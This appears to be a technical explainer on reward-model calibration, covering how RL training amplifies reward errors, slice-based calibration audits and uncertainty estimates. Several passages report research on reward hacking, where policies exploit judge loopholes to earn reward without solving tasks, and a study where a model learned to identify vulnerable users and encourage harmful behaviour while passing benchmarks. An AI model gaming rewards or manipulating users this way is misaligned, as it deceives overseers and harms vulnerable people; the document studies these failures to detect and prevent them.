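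*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) points out that many recent training runs have little or no penalty. GRPO limits extreme scores differently, by standardising them within each group of answers. If seven of eight answers tie and one scores higher, its standardised score is about 2.5 whether it leads by 6 points or 600. An inflated margin then does no more damage than a small one, but ranking a bad answer first still does harm.

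### Overestimates and underestimates

If all the candidates in best-of-N sampling are equally good, their scores differ only by their errors, and the method picks the answer with the largest error. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the resulting overestimate as the standard deviation of the errors times the expected maximum of N standard normal variables. This expected maximum is 1.0 for four answers, 1.8 for 16 and 2.5 for 100. The effect is known as the winner's curse in auctions, and *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) traces its general form, the optimizer's curse, to work by Smith and Winkler in 2006.

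The curse is worse when some scores are less reliable than others. For example, a reward model might score ten equally good answers, nine familiar and one unusual. If its errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the familiar answers and 2 on the unusual one, the unusual answer gets the highest score about 36% of the time, instead of the 10% expected if all the scores were equally reliable. When it does, its score is about 2.1 points too high on average. Selection therefore favours the kinds of answer that the reward model scores least reliably, even if it doesn't overrate them on average.

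Good calibration on past data doesn't stop optimisation from turning rare errors into harm. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that is accurate, stable and calibrated on historical data, yet the option it ranks highest is worthless. The model is wrong only in a small region, but choosing the highest-ranked option means choosing from that region.

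Underestimates do harm mainly when the answer is excellent. If answer 3 in the earlier example gets a score of −6 instead of its true 0, the average true reward hardly changes, because the policy should avoid that answer anyway. But if answer 3 is really worth 6 and gets a score of 0, training reaches an average true reward of 0.76, when correct scores would have given 4.35. That loss is larger than the one from the overestimate, but it is much harder to notice because the policy would write answer 3 only about 5 times in 1,000, so users would rarely see it.

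New comparisons are also more likely to correct the score of an overrated answer than that of an underrated one. If a developer collects new labels on the trained policy's own answers, an overrated answer makes up 69% of the sample, so annotators will soon correct its score, while an underrated answer makes up about 0.5% and may get no new labels.

Research on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards offers some evidence on this asymmetry. Here, a program or another model accepts or rejects each answer, so a wrong acceptance is an overestimate and a wrong rejection is an underestimate. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes both as undesirable but links wrong acceptances more directly to reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward without doing the task.

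*Checking the Checkers* (2026) compares results from many such studies. In one of them, flipping the verdict on up to 40% of questions at random mostly slowed learning, though one model collapsed at 30%. Wrong acceptances were more dangerous when the policy could learn to produce them. In a study that used a process reward model to grade whole answers, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy fell from 71% to 31% on a set of school maths problems.

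### Errors on rare answers and errors on rare prompts

Users choose the prompts, but optimisation can change how a policy answers all of them. If a reward model overrates some kind of answer whatever the question, the policy can learn to give that kind of answer to everyone. An error that affected 1% of answers before training may then affect most of them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the more general pattern, in which strong optimisation pushes a policy towards outputs that were poorly represented in the reward model's training data.

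Training can't make people send a rare prompt more often. Suppose a reward model's errors on one kind of request lower true reward by 0.5 each time, and one in 10,000 requests is of that kind. Average true reward falls by 0.00005, which no overall evaluation would detect, but the whole loss falls on the people who send that kind of request.

The boundary isn't strict, because a single network answers every prompt, so an update made for one prompt also changes the replies to others. *Wrong the Same Way* studied this sharing and found that it can both suppress and amplify reward hacking. Presumably it suppresses a hack that goes unrewarded on most prompts and amplifies one that is rewarded on enough of them.

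A rare kind of prompt may also be missing from the prompts used in reinforcement learning. The reward model then never scores answers to it during that training, so its errors on such prompts do no direct harm, although the policy may still apply bad behaviour learned on common prompts. In best-of-N sampling, the reward model scores candidate answers to whatever users send, so its errors on rare prompts can directly affect which answer it selects.

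### Which errors a policy finds

An error can't affect training if the policy never writes the answer that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested how far this predicts which errors a policy will exploit. Their judges were language models that accepted or rejected a policy's answer to a maths problem after comparing it with the correct answer. Such judges sometimes accept text that contains no solution, and the study covered 14 patterns of such text and seven judges.

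For each pattern, the authors measured two rates before training: how often the starting policy wrote it, and how often the judge wrongly accepted it. Multiplying them by the 256 answers in each training step gives the pattern's exposure, the expected number of undeserved rewards per step:

exposure = 256 × (rate of writing the pattern) × (rate of wrong acceptance)

Lyu and colleagues expected the policy to exploit the pattern with the highest exposure first. Their small policy almost never wrote any of the patterns on its own (19 cases in 174,760 answers), so they added the patterns to its fine-tuning data in different amounts, making a pattern common in one run and rare in another. They then trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, with the judge as the only source of reward and no KL penalty. They counted a pattern as exploited once the rate of wrong answers that showed it and that the judge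 accepted had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests.

Three of the 36 main runs were controls without added patterns. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure. It was the pattern the judge wrongly accepted most often in only 6 of those runs, and the one the policy wrote most often in 2. The policy exploited no pattern in the controls, although they used the most vulnerable judge.

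Six further runs, each with two added patterns, separated the two rates. These are two of the runs, which used the same judge:

| Run | Pattern | Written by the starting policy | Wrongly accepted | Exposure | Exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | From step 60 |
| 1 | B | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| 2 | B | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | From step 60 |
| 2 | C | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

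The judge accepted pattern B equally often in both runs, but the policy exploited it only in the run where it wrote B more often at the start. The prediction was right in all six runs.

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether it would be exploited. On hard problems, policies exploited a judge with a balanced accuracy of 97.9% in all three runs, and another with 93.3% in one run. Blocking the pattern that a policy had exploited delayed the next exploit by only 10 or 20 steps. In some runs, the policy later switched to a second pattern that the judge accepted more often, so initial exposure predicts only where exploitation starts.

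Every case of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the policy had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. A wrongly accepted answer to a hard problem is often the only one rewarded in its group, and GRPO gives it about 2.6 times the weight it would have on an easy problem. Rare prompts may carry a similar risk if the policy seldom answers them well, though Lyu and colleagues didn't test this.

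The study used one small policy, maths problems and patterns that the researchers had added themselves. Its judges gave a yes or no, whereas a reward model gives a score. But the formula for the penalised policy has a similar structure, because it weights each answer by its starting probability times a factor that grows with its score. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) also found that a checker's average error rate can't predict the damage from wrong acceptances, which depends on how often the behaviour appears at the start and how well it matches true reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports runs that all began with some exploits present. Acceptance rose while correctness fell from the outset in some of these runs, and both rose throughout in others.

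Small changes to the policy can make an error reachable. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which 1.2% of the fine-tuning examples contained reward hacking. Two of the six models trained on this data began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. The other four hacked little or not at all. Reward models can also have severe errors far outside ordinary text. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) showed that leading reward models give random text low scores but can score some meaningless text above good answers.

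### Misjudging the best answers

Training moves a policy towards high-scoring answers, so it relies on the reward model's judgment of them most. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, a paper accepted at the ICLR 2026 conference, worked out the consequences. They assume that the true quality of the starting policy's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the reward model gives out the same range of scores but may assign them to the wrong answers. The penalised policy's average true quality is then

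∫ g(u) exp(λu) du / ∫ exp(λu) du, with u running from 0 to 1

where g(u) is the true quality of the answers that score u. The exponential puts most of the weight on high scores. At λ = 10, the top tenth of scores carries 63% of it. The divergence from the starting policy depends only on λ, so different mistakes can be compared fairly. These are the values of the formula for some simple ones:

| Mistake in the ranking | λ = 10 | λ = 30 | No penalty |
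|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Bottom half in reverse order | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Top half in reverse order | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Top tenth in reverse order | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Bottom nine tenths in reverse order | 0.64 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

Reversing the ranking of the bottom half barely lowers quality, while reversing the top half lowers it by a third or more. The paper concludes that a reward model which ranks the best answers correctly is good enough to guide training. The last two rows show that this depends on how strongly training optimises the reward. At λ = 10, errors in the bottom nine tenths do far more damage than errors in the top tenth, and the damage is equal only at about λ = 30.

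The theorem covers only misranking, which is part of the problem. In its setup, scores can't exceed 1, which rules out an inflated score like the 6 in the earlier example. The score also depends only on true quality, so the reward model can't prefer the longer of two equally good answers. The "tail" in the title means answers of unusually high quality, which are rare in the starting policy's output and often but not necessarily rare in the comparison data.

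The experiments replaced the usual reward model with rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria that a language model writes for each prompt. With the initial rubrics, scores agreed with a judge on 66% of pairs of answers from a weaker model but only 40% of pairs from a stronger one. Ties counted as errors, so 40% isn't necessarily worse than chance. The researchers then had a language model refine the rubrics by looking for differences between pairs of very good answers. With four pairs per prompt, agreement on the stronger model's answers rose to 49%.

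Better rubrics also led to better policies. On medical prompts, the trained policy beat a stronger model 22% of the time with the initial rubrics and 34% with rubrics refined on a varied set of very good answers. In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, while those trained on the refined rubrics declined much later. This mostly fits the theory, but the rubrics that gave the best policies were slightly less accurate on the stronger model's answers (48%) than the second-best rubrics. The same language model wrote the rubrics and judged the results. *Chasing the Tail* didn't measure calibration, so it supports the claim that errors at the top matter but doesn't show that overconfidence causes them.

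### Who bears the harm

The harm to people with unusual needs is inferred from how training works. Suppose a blind user's software reads answers aloud and handles tables badly. If annotators mostly preferred tables and few comparisons involved requests from users like this one, the reward model may score a table 2 points higher than plain prose. With λ = 1, training then multiplies the odds of a table by 7.4. Each step is plausible, but the size of the effect would depend on whether the reward model has learned from other prompts to respect a user's stated needs.

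The evidence about reward models is more direct for speakers of African American Language. Besides the drop in accuracy, Mire and colleagues found individual reversals with clear safety implications. In one, the reward model scored a refusal higher when a user asked for a partner's phone PIN in mainstream English, but scored an answer that revealed a PIN higher when the question was in African American Language. The reward models also favoured replies in mainstream English to prompts in African American Language. A policy trained on these scores would probably reply in the same way, but the study didn't test that, and Mire and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reply speakers would want.

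Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found a less consistent pattern. She gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in standard English and in African American Vernacular English, with the same correct answer each time. Eight showed statistically significant differences in score between the two versions, but the differences were small and changed direction between tasks. Standard English scored higher on algorithm problems, and the dialect scored higher on logic and planning.

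These differences alone wouldn't affect training, because the dialect was in the prompt and an equal shift in all the scores for one prompt cancels out. Training would cause harm only if the reward model ranked answers differently depending on the dialect, as Mire and colleagues observed. Yang also found that language models were about 3 percentage points less accurate on problems in the dialect, which disadvantages its speakers. She trained no models, so she can't attribute this gap to reward models.

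People with minority opinions could lose out on contested prompts. If 60% of users prefer one answer, a calibrated margin of 0.4 and an even starting policy give a 60/40 split at λ = 1. The margin of 3.8 that a large majority vote would produce cuts the minority's answer to 2%. Even with a calibrated reward model, the minority's answer ends up at 0.7% if the starting policy favours the majority's answer by 99 to 1. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme form of this "preference collapse" and found that a starting model often gave one of two answers a far higher probability than the other. Those probabilities are for exact wordings, and an opinion can survive in other wordings, so the loss of whole viewpoints is still an inference.

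The strongest evidence that training can harm a small group comes from a simulation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained a language model on ratings from simulated users, without a learned reward model. In one setting, users discussed problems such as substance abuse with the model. Most rated it highly for good advice, but some did so when it encouraged the harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognise them from the conversation and encourage the behaviour, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

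The ratings in this experiment came directly from the simulated users rather than from an overconfident reward model, but a reward model that made the same mistake about the same 2% of users would give the policy a similar incentive. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to stop the behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. After training with 2% vulnerable users, the model scored the same as before on standard benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

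## Finding overconfident slices

A calibration figure for a whole dataset can look good even if the reward model is badly overconfident on rare prompts. Suppose that confidence exceeds accuracy by 2 points on 98% of pairs and by 25 points on the other 2%. The overall gap is

0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 25 = 2.46 points

Removing all the overconfidence on the rare pairs would lower this figure by only half a point. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel, as in the earlier example with 900 comparisons on common prompts and 100 on rare ones.

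Finding such errors takes an audit of separate slices, meaning subsets of the evaluation data whose members share some property:

1. Define the slices before looking at any results.
2. Collect fresh labels for each slice.
3. Subtract accuracy from mean confidence in each slice.
4. Attach an interval to each gap.
5. Correct for the number of slices.

### Choosing slices and collecting labels

Developers need to choose the slices before they see the results, because anyone who divides the same results in enough ways will eventually find a subset that looks bad by chance. Topic and language are obvious choices, but the number of near neighbours in the training data measures rarity more directly. A developer can use a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, so that similar prompts get similar lists, and then count the training prompts within a fixed distance. One slice might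 hold prompts with fewer than 10 neighbours, and another those with 10 to 100. It makes sense to slice answers the same way, since LeVine and colleagues found that unfamiliar answers hurt calibration more than unfamiliar prompts did.

Annotator disagreement is also a useful property, but the annotators who define the slice shouldn't also supply the labels for measuring accuracy, because reusing their labels can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose a reward model gives one answer in every pair a 70% chance of being preferred, and 70% of people do prefer that answer, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Two annotators judge each pair. They agree on 58% of pairs, and on those their labels match the model's choice 84% of the time, so the model looks underconfident by 14 points. On the pairs where they disagree, exactly half the labels match, so the model looks overconfident by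 20 points.

The labels must be new because the reward model has already fitted its training labels, so its accuracy on them overstates its accuracy on new pairs. If a slice makes up 2% of the data, a random sample of 10,000 pairs would include only about 200 from it. Sampling each slice separately gives the same 200 pairs with only 200 labels. The answers should come from the policy that the developer is training or using, because a reward model can be calibrated on one policy's answers and overconfident on another's. On prompts where annotators disagree, the developer also needs each annotator's choice, because majority votes hide overconfidence about individual preferences.

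### What 200 labels can show

If a reward model is right on 65% of 200 pairs, the usual 95% interval for its accuracy is

65% ± 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 200) = 65% ± 6.6 points

The gap between confidence and accuracy has about the same margin of error as the accuracy itself, because the developer can compute the mean confidence on those pairs exactly. A gap of 25 points would clearly exceed that margin, while a gap of 5 could easily be chance.

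This formula relies on a normal approximation that fails in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated evaluations whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails when a model gets everything right. For 20 correct answers out of 20, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval, an alternative they recommend, runs from 84% to 100%. For 130 out of 200, the two methods give almost the same interval, so the choice matters most for very small slices and for accuracies near 100%.

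A reward model that misjudges one answer to a prompt will often misjudge others, so pairs that share a prompt carry less information than independent pairs. If the 200 pairs consist of four pairs for each of 50 prompts, and errors on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, they carry about as much information as 105 independent pairs. The margin of error grows from 6.6 to 9.1 points. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction for such clusters also gives intervals that are too narrow in small samples, so collecting more prompts is better than collecting more pairs per prompt.

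Expected calibration error (ECE) works badly on small slices, because chance deviations in different bins add up instead of cancelling. Take a perfectly calibrated model with confidences spread evenly between 50% and 80%, and divide 200 pairs equally among the bins:

| Bins | Pairs per bin | Average ECE of a perfectly calibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 8.2 points |
| 5 | 40 | 5.9 points |
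| 2 | 100 | 3.7 points |
| 1 | 200 | 2.6 points |

With ten bins, a model whose confidence was 10 points too high throughout would have an average ECE of about 12, which is hard to distinguish from 8. Rare slices therefore tend to look worse calibrated than common ones simply because they are smaller.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, studied this bias with simulated models whose true calibration they had set. They used a version of the ECE that squares the gaps. With fewer than 500 samples, they could reliably detect only errors above 10 points, and detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000. Bins with equal numbers of samples gave less biased results than the more common equal-width bins. They also compared two other methods. Adding bins for as long as accuracy rises with confidence from each bin to the next worked better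 for miscalibrated models, while estimating the bias in each bin and subtracting it worked better for perfectly calibrated ones.

For a slice of a few hundred pairs, the best starting point is the signed gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. It has the smallest chance error and shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident overall. But errors within the slice can cancel, for example if the model is overconfident when it is very sure and underconfident otherwise. Grouping the pairs into two or three confidence bins would reveal this, but the estimates would be noisier and couldn't show exactly the confidence level at which overconfidence begins.

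The Brier score needs no bins, but it mixes calibration with difficulty. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.09 on a slice where its confidence is always 90% and 0.23 on one where it is always 65%. If its confidence on the second slice were 85% while its accuracy stayed at 65%, it would score 0.27, so most of the difference between the slices would still come from difficulty. The Brier score is therefore good for comparing two reward models on the same slice but poor for comparing slices.

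In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) keep the signed gap but avoid the cancellation. They fit a correction to part of the labelled data and use it to predict, for each remaining pair, whether the confidence is too high or too low. They then count confidence minus outcome (1 or 0) if the prediction is "too high", and outcome minus confidence if it is "too low". The average of these numbers estimates the calibration error, and adding up the two kinds separately splits it into overconfidence and underconfidence. The estimate averages zero for a perfectly calibrated model, so small slices no longer look miscalibrated just because they are small. However, wrong predictions about direction make the estimate too low, and with 200 pairs the correction has little data to learn from.

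### Testing many slices

An audit of 39 slices with 200 pairs each would probably find a slice that looks badly overconfident even if the reward model were perfectly calibrated on all of them. With accuracies near 65%, the worst slice would look overconfident by about 7 points on average. Researchers who work on multicalibration, which requires calibration on many overlapping groups at once, often report the worst group alongside the average. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) does this for topics in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. A worst-group figure is hard to interpret without knowing how large it would be by chance.

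The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a common correction. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged slices that don't deserve their flag. The developer first chooses a tolerance, such as 5 points, and computes a p-value for each slice, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the true gap were only 5 points. The next step is to sort the slices by p-value and compare the first with 1/K of the chosen rate, the second with 2/K and so on, where K is the number of slices. The procedure flags every slice down to the last one whose p-value is below its cut-off. Here is an invented audit with 200 pairs per slice and a false discovery rate of 10%:

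| Slice | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap (95% interval) | p-value | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funeral planning | 85% | 65% | 20 (13 to 27) | <0.001 | 0.017 |
| Few near neighbours | 82% | 69% | 13 (7 to 19) | 0.007 | 0.033 |
| Tamil | 79% | 68% | 11 (5 to 17) | 0.034 | 0.050 |
| Role play | 80% | 71% | 9 (3 to 15) | 0.11 | 0.067 |
| Coding | 84% | 80% | 4 (−2 to 10) | 0.64 | 0.083 |
| Everyday advice | 78% | 77% | 1 (−5 to 7) | 0.91 | 0.100 |

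The procedure flags the first three. The model is probably overconfident on role play too, since the interval excludes zero, but the data don't show that the gap exceeds 5 points.

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) uses the same kind of error control to flag groups on which a model performs worse than a tolerance allows. It argues that a false flag does less harm than a false certificate of good performance, so certificates need a stricter standard. In the invented audit, no slice would qualify for a certificate, because even the interval for everyday advice reaches 7 points, which is above the tolerance.

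The test is unlikely to flag very small slices. With 200 pairs, it has an 80% chance of flagging a slice only if the true gap is at least about 13 points, and correcting for many slices raises the required gap. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) simulates a harder case, with 1,000 observations spread over 26 groups, or about 38 each, and reports the share of violations each method misses and the share of flags that are false. A developer should estimate both before paying for labels, since a long list of tiny slices may reveal less than a short list of larger ones. Flagged slices also tend to have gaps exaggerated by chance, so it is worth measuring them again on new labels before deciding how large a correction they need.

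### Searching for slices automatically

The worst errors may not match any topic or language that a developer thought of. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) search for regions of miscalibrated inputs without predefined categories. They train a small network on the language model's internal features to place inputs with similar calibration errors close together. The estimated error for a new input is a weighted average of outcome minus confidence over its neighbours. A penalty on isolated points keeps the network from mistaking noise in a single label for a pattern, and they use separate test data to check whether the regions are real.

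In a simulation with three groups of inputs, one overconfident, one underconfident and one calibrated, the overall calibration plot looked almost perfect, but the method recovered the hidden errors with a correlation of 0.95. In tests of twelve language models on four datasets, 18 of the 48 model-dataset pairs had a calibration error at least 6 points higher in the worst region than overall.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar had language models judge pairs of answers from one of the datasets, HH-RLHF, which records the answer people preferred in each pair. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the overall error was moderate, but some regions had large errors in opposite directions. These errors were in the judge's estimate of the probability that the first answer shown was better, and the "overconfident" regions are those where it overestimated this probability. That could reflect a bias towards whichever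 answer comes first rather than too much confidence in the answer it rated higher.

The method is also better suited to common errors than rare ones. In the 18 combinations with large differences, the worst region held 41% of the test data on average. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn that it may miss failures on underrepresented groups, because it can only learn from the labels it has. A developer who has already defined slices by rarity could use the method to find more candidates, which would need fresh labels like the others.

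### Detecting unfamiliar pairs from scores alone

Many developers use reward models whose training data they have never seen, so they can't count near neighbours. LeVine and colleagues tested a detector that needs only the two scores. They adapted the energy score, a measure that researchers use to spot unfamiliar inputs to classifiers:

energy = −log(e^r(x, A) + e^r(x, B))

The energy is high when both scores are low. The idea is that training raises the scores of answers that resemble good answers in the training data, so a pair in which neither answer scores well is probably unfamiliar. They tested it on the translated summaries they had used to measure calibration. Here, the AUROC is the probability that an unfamiliar pair has a higher energy than a familiar one:

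| Translated part | AUROC | Unfamiliar pairs missed when 95% of familiar pairs pass |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 63% | 72% |
| Answers only | 73% | 71% |
| Both | 77% | 60% |

Used to find rare prompts, such a detector would produce mostly false alarms. If 200 of 10,000 pairs have unfamiliar prompts, the threshold in the last column would flag 57 of them along with 490 familiar pairs. Detection was better on heavily scrambled text, but developers have little need for a detector to find such text.

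A more basic weakness of the formula is that adding a constant to every score for one prompt lowers the energy by that constant but leaves the confidence unchanged. Two answers with scores of 2 and 1 have an energy of −2.3, and two with scores of 7 and 6 have an energy of −7.3, although the confidence is 73% in both cases. The detector would rate the first pair as far less familiar because of a difference that the training data never determined.

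In practice, similar prompts tend to get similar constants, because one network produces all the scores. Ordinary classifiers can also shift all their outputs by a constant, yet the energy score does well on classifier benchmarks, which is why LeVine and colleagues chose it. It also beat the model's own confidence at detecting scrambled text. But energy can't distinguish an unfamiliar pair from two poor answers to a familiar question, since low scores produce high energy in both cases. A developer who can train several reward models could instead check whether their margins disagree, since adding a constant to both scores doesn't change the margin.

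Unfamiliarity is also a poor proxy for overconfidence. In the same study, calibration was better with translated prompts than with English ones, so an auditor who followed the energy score would have labeled pairs on which the reward model was comparatively well calibrated. The score may help an auditor choose which pairs to label first, but the auditor needs the labels to tell whether the confidence is too high.

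### Changing one feature at a time

Slices group existing prompts and answers, so two slices can differ in many ways. Controlled edits isolate a single feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used them to test length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to 100 prompts to add more of it, then rewrote the results to take it out again. The paper compared the two rewritten versions so that side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and four reward models scored it.

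The paper defines skew as the share of pairs in which the edited version wins. Skew is hard to interpret without comparing it with human choices. The reward models preferred the version with list formatting 89.5% of the time, but people also preferred it, so the high skew alone doesn't show a strong bias. The models preferred the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, close to an even split, while people preferred it only 20.9% of the time. The models preferred longer answers 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people.

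The paper defines miscalibration as the share of pairs on which the reward model disagreed with the majority of the three judges. It was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, about 41% for sycophancy and 13% for list formatting. This measures accuracy, but the same pairs could also be used to measure calibration, by comparing the average probability the reward model gives the edited version with the share of individual judgments that favour that version. Repeating the test with prompts from a rare slice would show whether a shortcut causes more overconfidence there.

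In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured how much each of ten kinds of edit to benchmark pairs lowered the probability that a reward model gave to the correct answer. To test whether a drop could be chance, they randomly flipped the signs of the individual changes many times and counted how often the average came out as large as the real one. They then applied a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the share of false positives when many tests are run. On ordinary chat, translating the answers significantly lowered the probability for 22 of the 26 reward models, replacing words with synonyms for 20, and adding typing errors to the prompt for 11.

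A lower probability can be better calibrated. If a reward model gave 95% to answers that were right 75% of the time, a drop to 80% would be an improvement, provided its accuracy didn't fall. But when Zang and colleagues trained policies with ten of the reward models, with and without similar edits in training, the reward models with larger drops produced policies that suffered more from the edits (a rank correlation of −0.88). They had picked five low-risk and five high-risk reward models, though, and leaving out the middle tends to make a correlation look stronger.

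### Retraining on edited pairs

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also tried to remove the biases it found. For each feature, it took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, rewrote the losing answer to add it, and kept the original winner. Further training on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature taught the reward models that the feature alone doesn't make an answer better. Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average distance between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

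The averages hide large differences between features. The changes below are in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in disagreement with the majority | Agreement among the judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) | 86% |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) | 77% |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) | 72% |
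| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) | 74% |
| List formatting | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) | 81% |

Only vagueness and jargon show a clear reduction in disagreement. The intervals are calculated as if the original and retrained models had judged different pairs, but they judged the same ones, so a paired analysis like that of Zang and colleagues would probably give narrower intervals. The paper attributes the increases for sycophancy and list formatting to overcorrection, since the original models favoured these features no more than people did. Checking human preferences first would have shown no excess to remove.

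The human majority vote is also a weak standard for some features. In the last column, a unanimous vote counts as 100% agreement and a two-to-one vote as 67%. Three judges flipping coins would average 75%, which is higher than the figures for length and sycophancy. The comparison is rough because the judges could also declare a tie, but the majority's choice on these pairs may often have been luck. A reward model can't be expected to match those choices, so moderate confidence would be appropriate.

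An auditor who uses this method has to know which features to test. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to propose them. For each pair of answers, the model suggests behaviours that might explain why one scored higher. Another model then adds each suggested behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A suggestion passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. Even the best version's suggestions passed less than half the time, so they need checking. On one reward model, the suggestions led to six suspected shortcuts, including restating the user's situation and adding a precise-looking range of uncertainty.

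He and colleagues then retrained three reward models on pairs that targeted such shortcuts. Unlike *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, they also trained each model on an equal amount of general preference data for comparison. These are the accuracies on RewardHackBench, a benchmark of answers that exploit shortcuts:

| Reward model | Original | General data | Targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
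| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

General data alone produced 60 to 70% of the improvement. On a second benchmark of biases, it produced less than a third of the improvement for the first two models, so how much targeting helps depends on the benchmark. Without this comparison, a developer could credit the edited pairs with gains that any extra preference data would have produced.

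## Estimating uncertainty and acting on it

An audit needs fresh labels for every slice, so it can't cover every prompt that users will send. An uncertainty estimate can be computed for every score without new labels. It should be large where the reward model was trained on few relevant comparisons, and a developer can then lower the score, ask a better judge or collect more labels. But most uncertainty estimates rely on the same internal features as the scores, so they can be wrong on the same prompts.

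### Training several models and comparing them

The most common method is an ensemble, a set of reward models like the ten in the earlier example, which differed only in their random starting points. Sometimes the members also see different comparisons. The mean of their scores serves as the reward r, and the standard deviation serves as the uncertainty u. (The members' disagreement is meant to reflect missing data, unlike the disagreement in the collections of Halpern and colleagues, which stands for differences between people.)

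Training several full language models is expensive, so developers use cheaper versions:

- An ensemble of heads keeps one language model frozen and trains several small networks on its last-layer features.
- An ensemble of adapters adds a small set of trainable weights throughout the language model for each member, so the members can develop different features.
- Dropout at test time needs only one trained model. It scores the same answer many times, each time with a different random set of features switched off.

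All three can register harmless differences between ensemble members as uncertainty. If one member scores two answers 2 and 1 and another scores them 7 and 6, the standard deviation of each answer's score is about 3.5, even though both margins are 1. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) warns that high ensemble variance may mean only that the members settled on different but equivalent solutions. *RewardUQ* reduces the problem with a training penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which keeps every member's scores centred near zero. Taking the standard deviation of the margins avoids the problem entirely.

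### A Bayesian last layer

A Bayesian last layer gets its uncertainty from a formula instead of from repeated training. It treats the features z of a prompt and answer as fixed and computes the score as r = w · z, so that only the weights w are uncertain. The derivation has four steps:

1. Assume that before training each weight follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/α. By Bayes' rule, the negative logarithm of the weights' probability after training is, up to a constant, L(w) = (sum of the Bradley-Terry losses) + (α/2)‖w‖².
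2. Training finds the weights ŵ that minimise L. The slope there is zero, so nearby L(w) ≈ L(ŵ) + ½(w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ), where H is the matrix of second derivatives.
3. A normal distribution with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹ has exactly this negative logarithm. Using it in place of the true distribution is called the Laplace approximation.
4. The score w · z is then also normally distributed, with variance zᵀH⁻¹z.

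The uncertainty is therefore

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), with H = αI + sum over comparisons of p(1 − p) d dᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, d is the difference between the two answers' features and p is the predicted probability. Each comparison adds to H in the direction in which its two answers differ, and this lowers u in that direction. *RewardUQ* leaves out the factor p(1 − p), because it changes whenever the weights do and would force a developer who keeps adding labels to recompute the whole sum.

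The formula is easy to check with a single feature. Let z = 1, α = 1 and d = 1 in every comparison. Without the factor, H is the number of comparisons plus one, and u is one over its square root:

| Comparisons | u without the factor | u with it, if p = 50% | u with it, if p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
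| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

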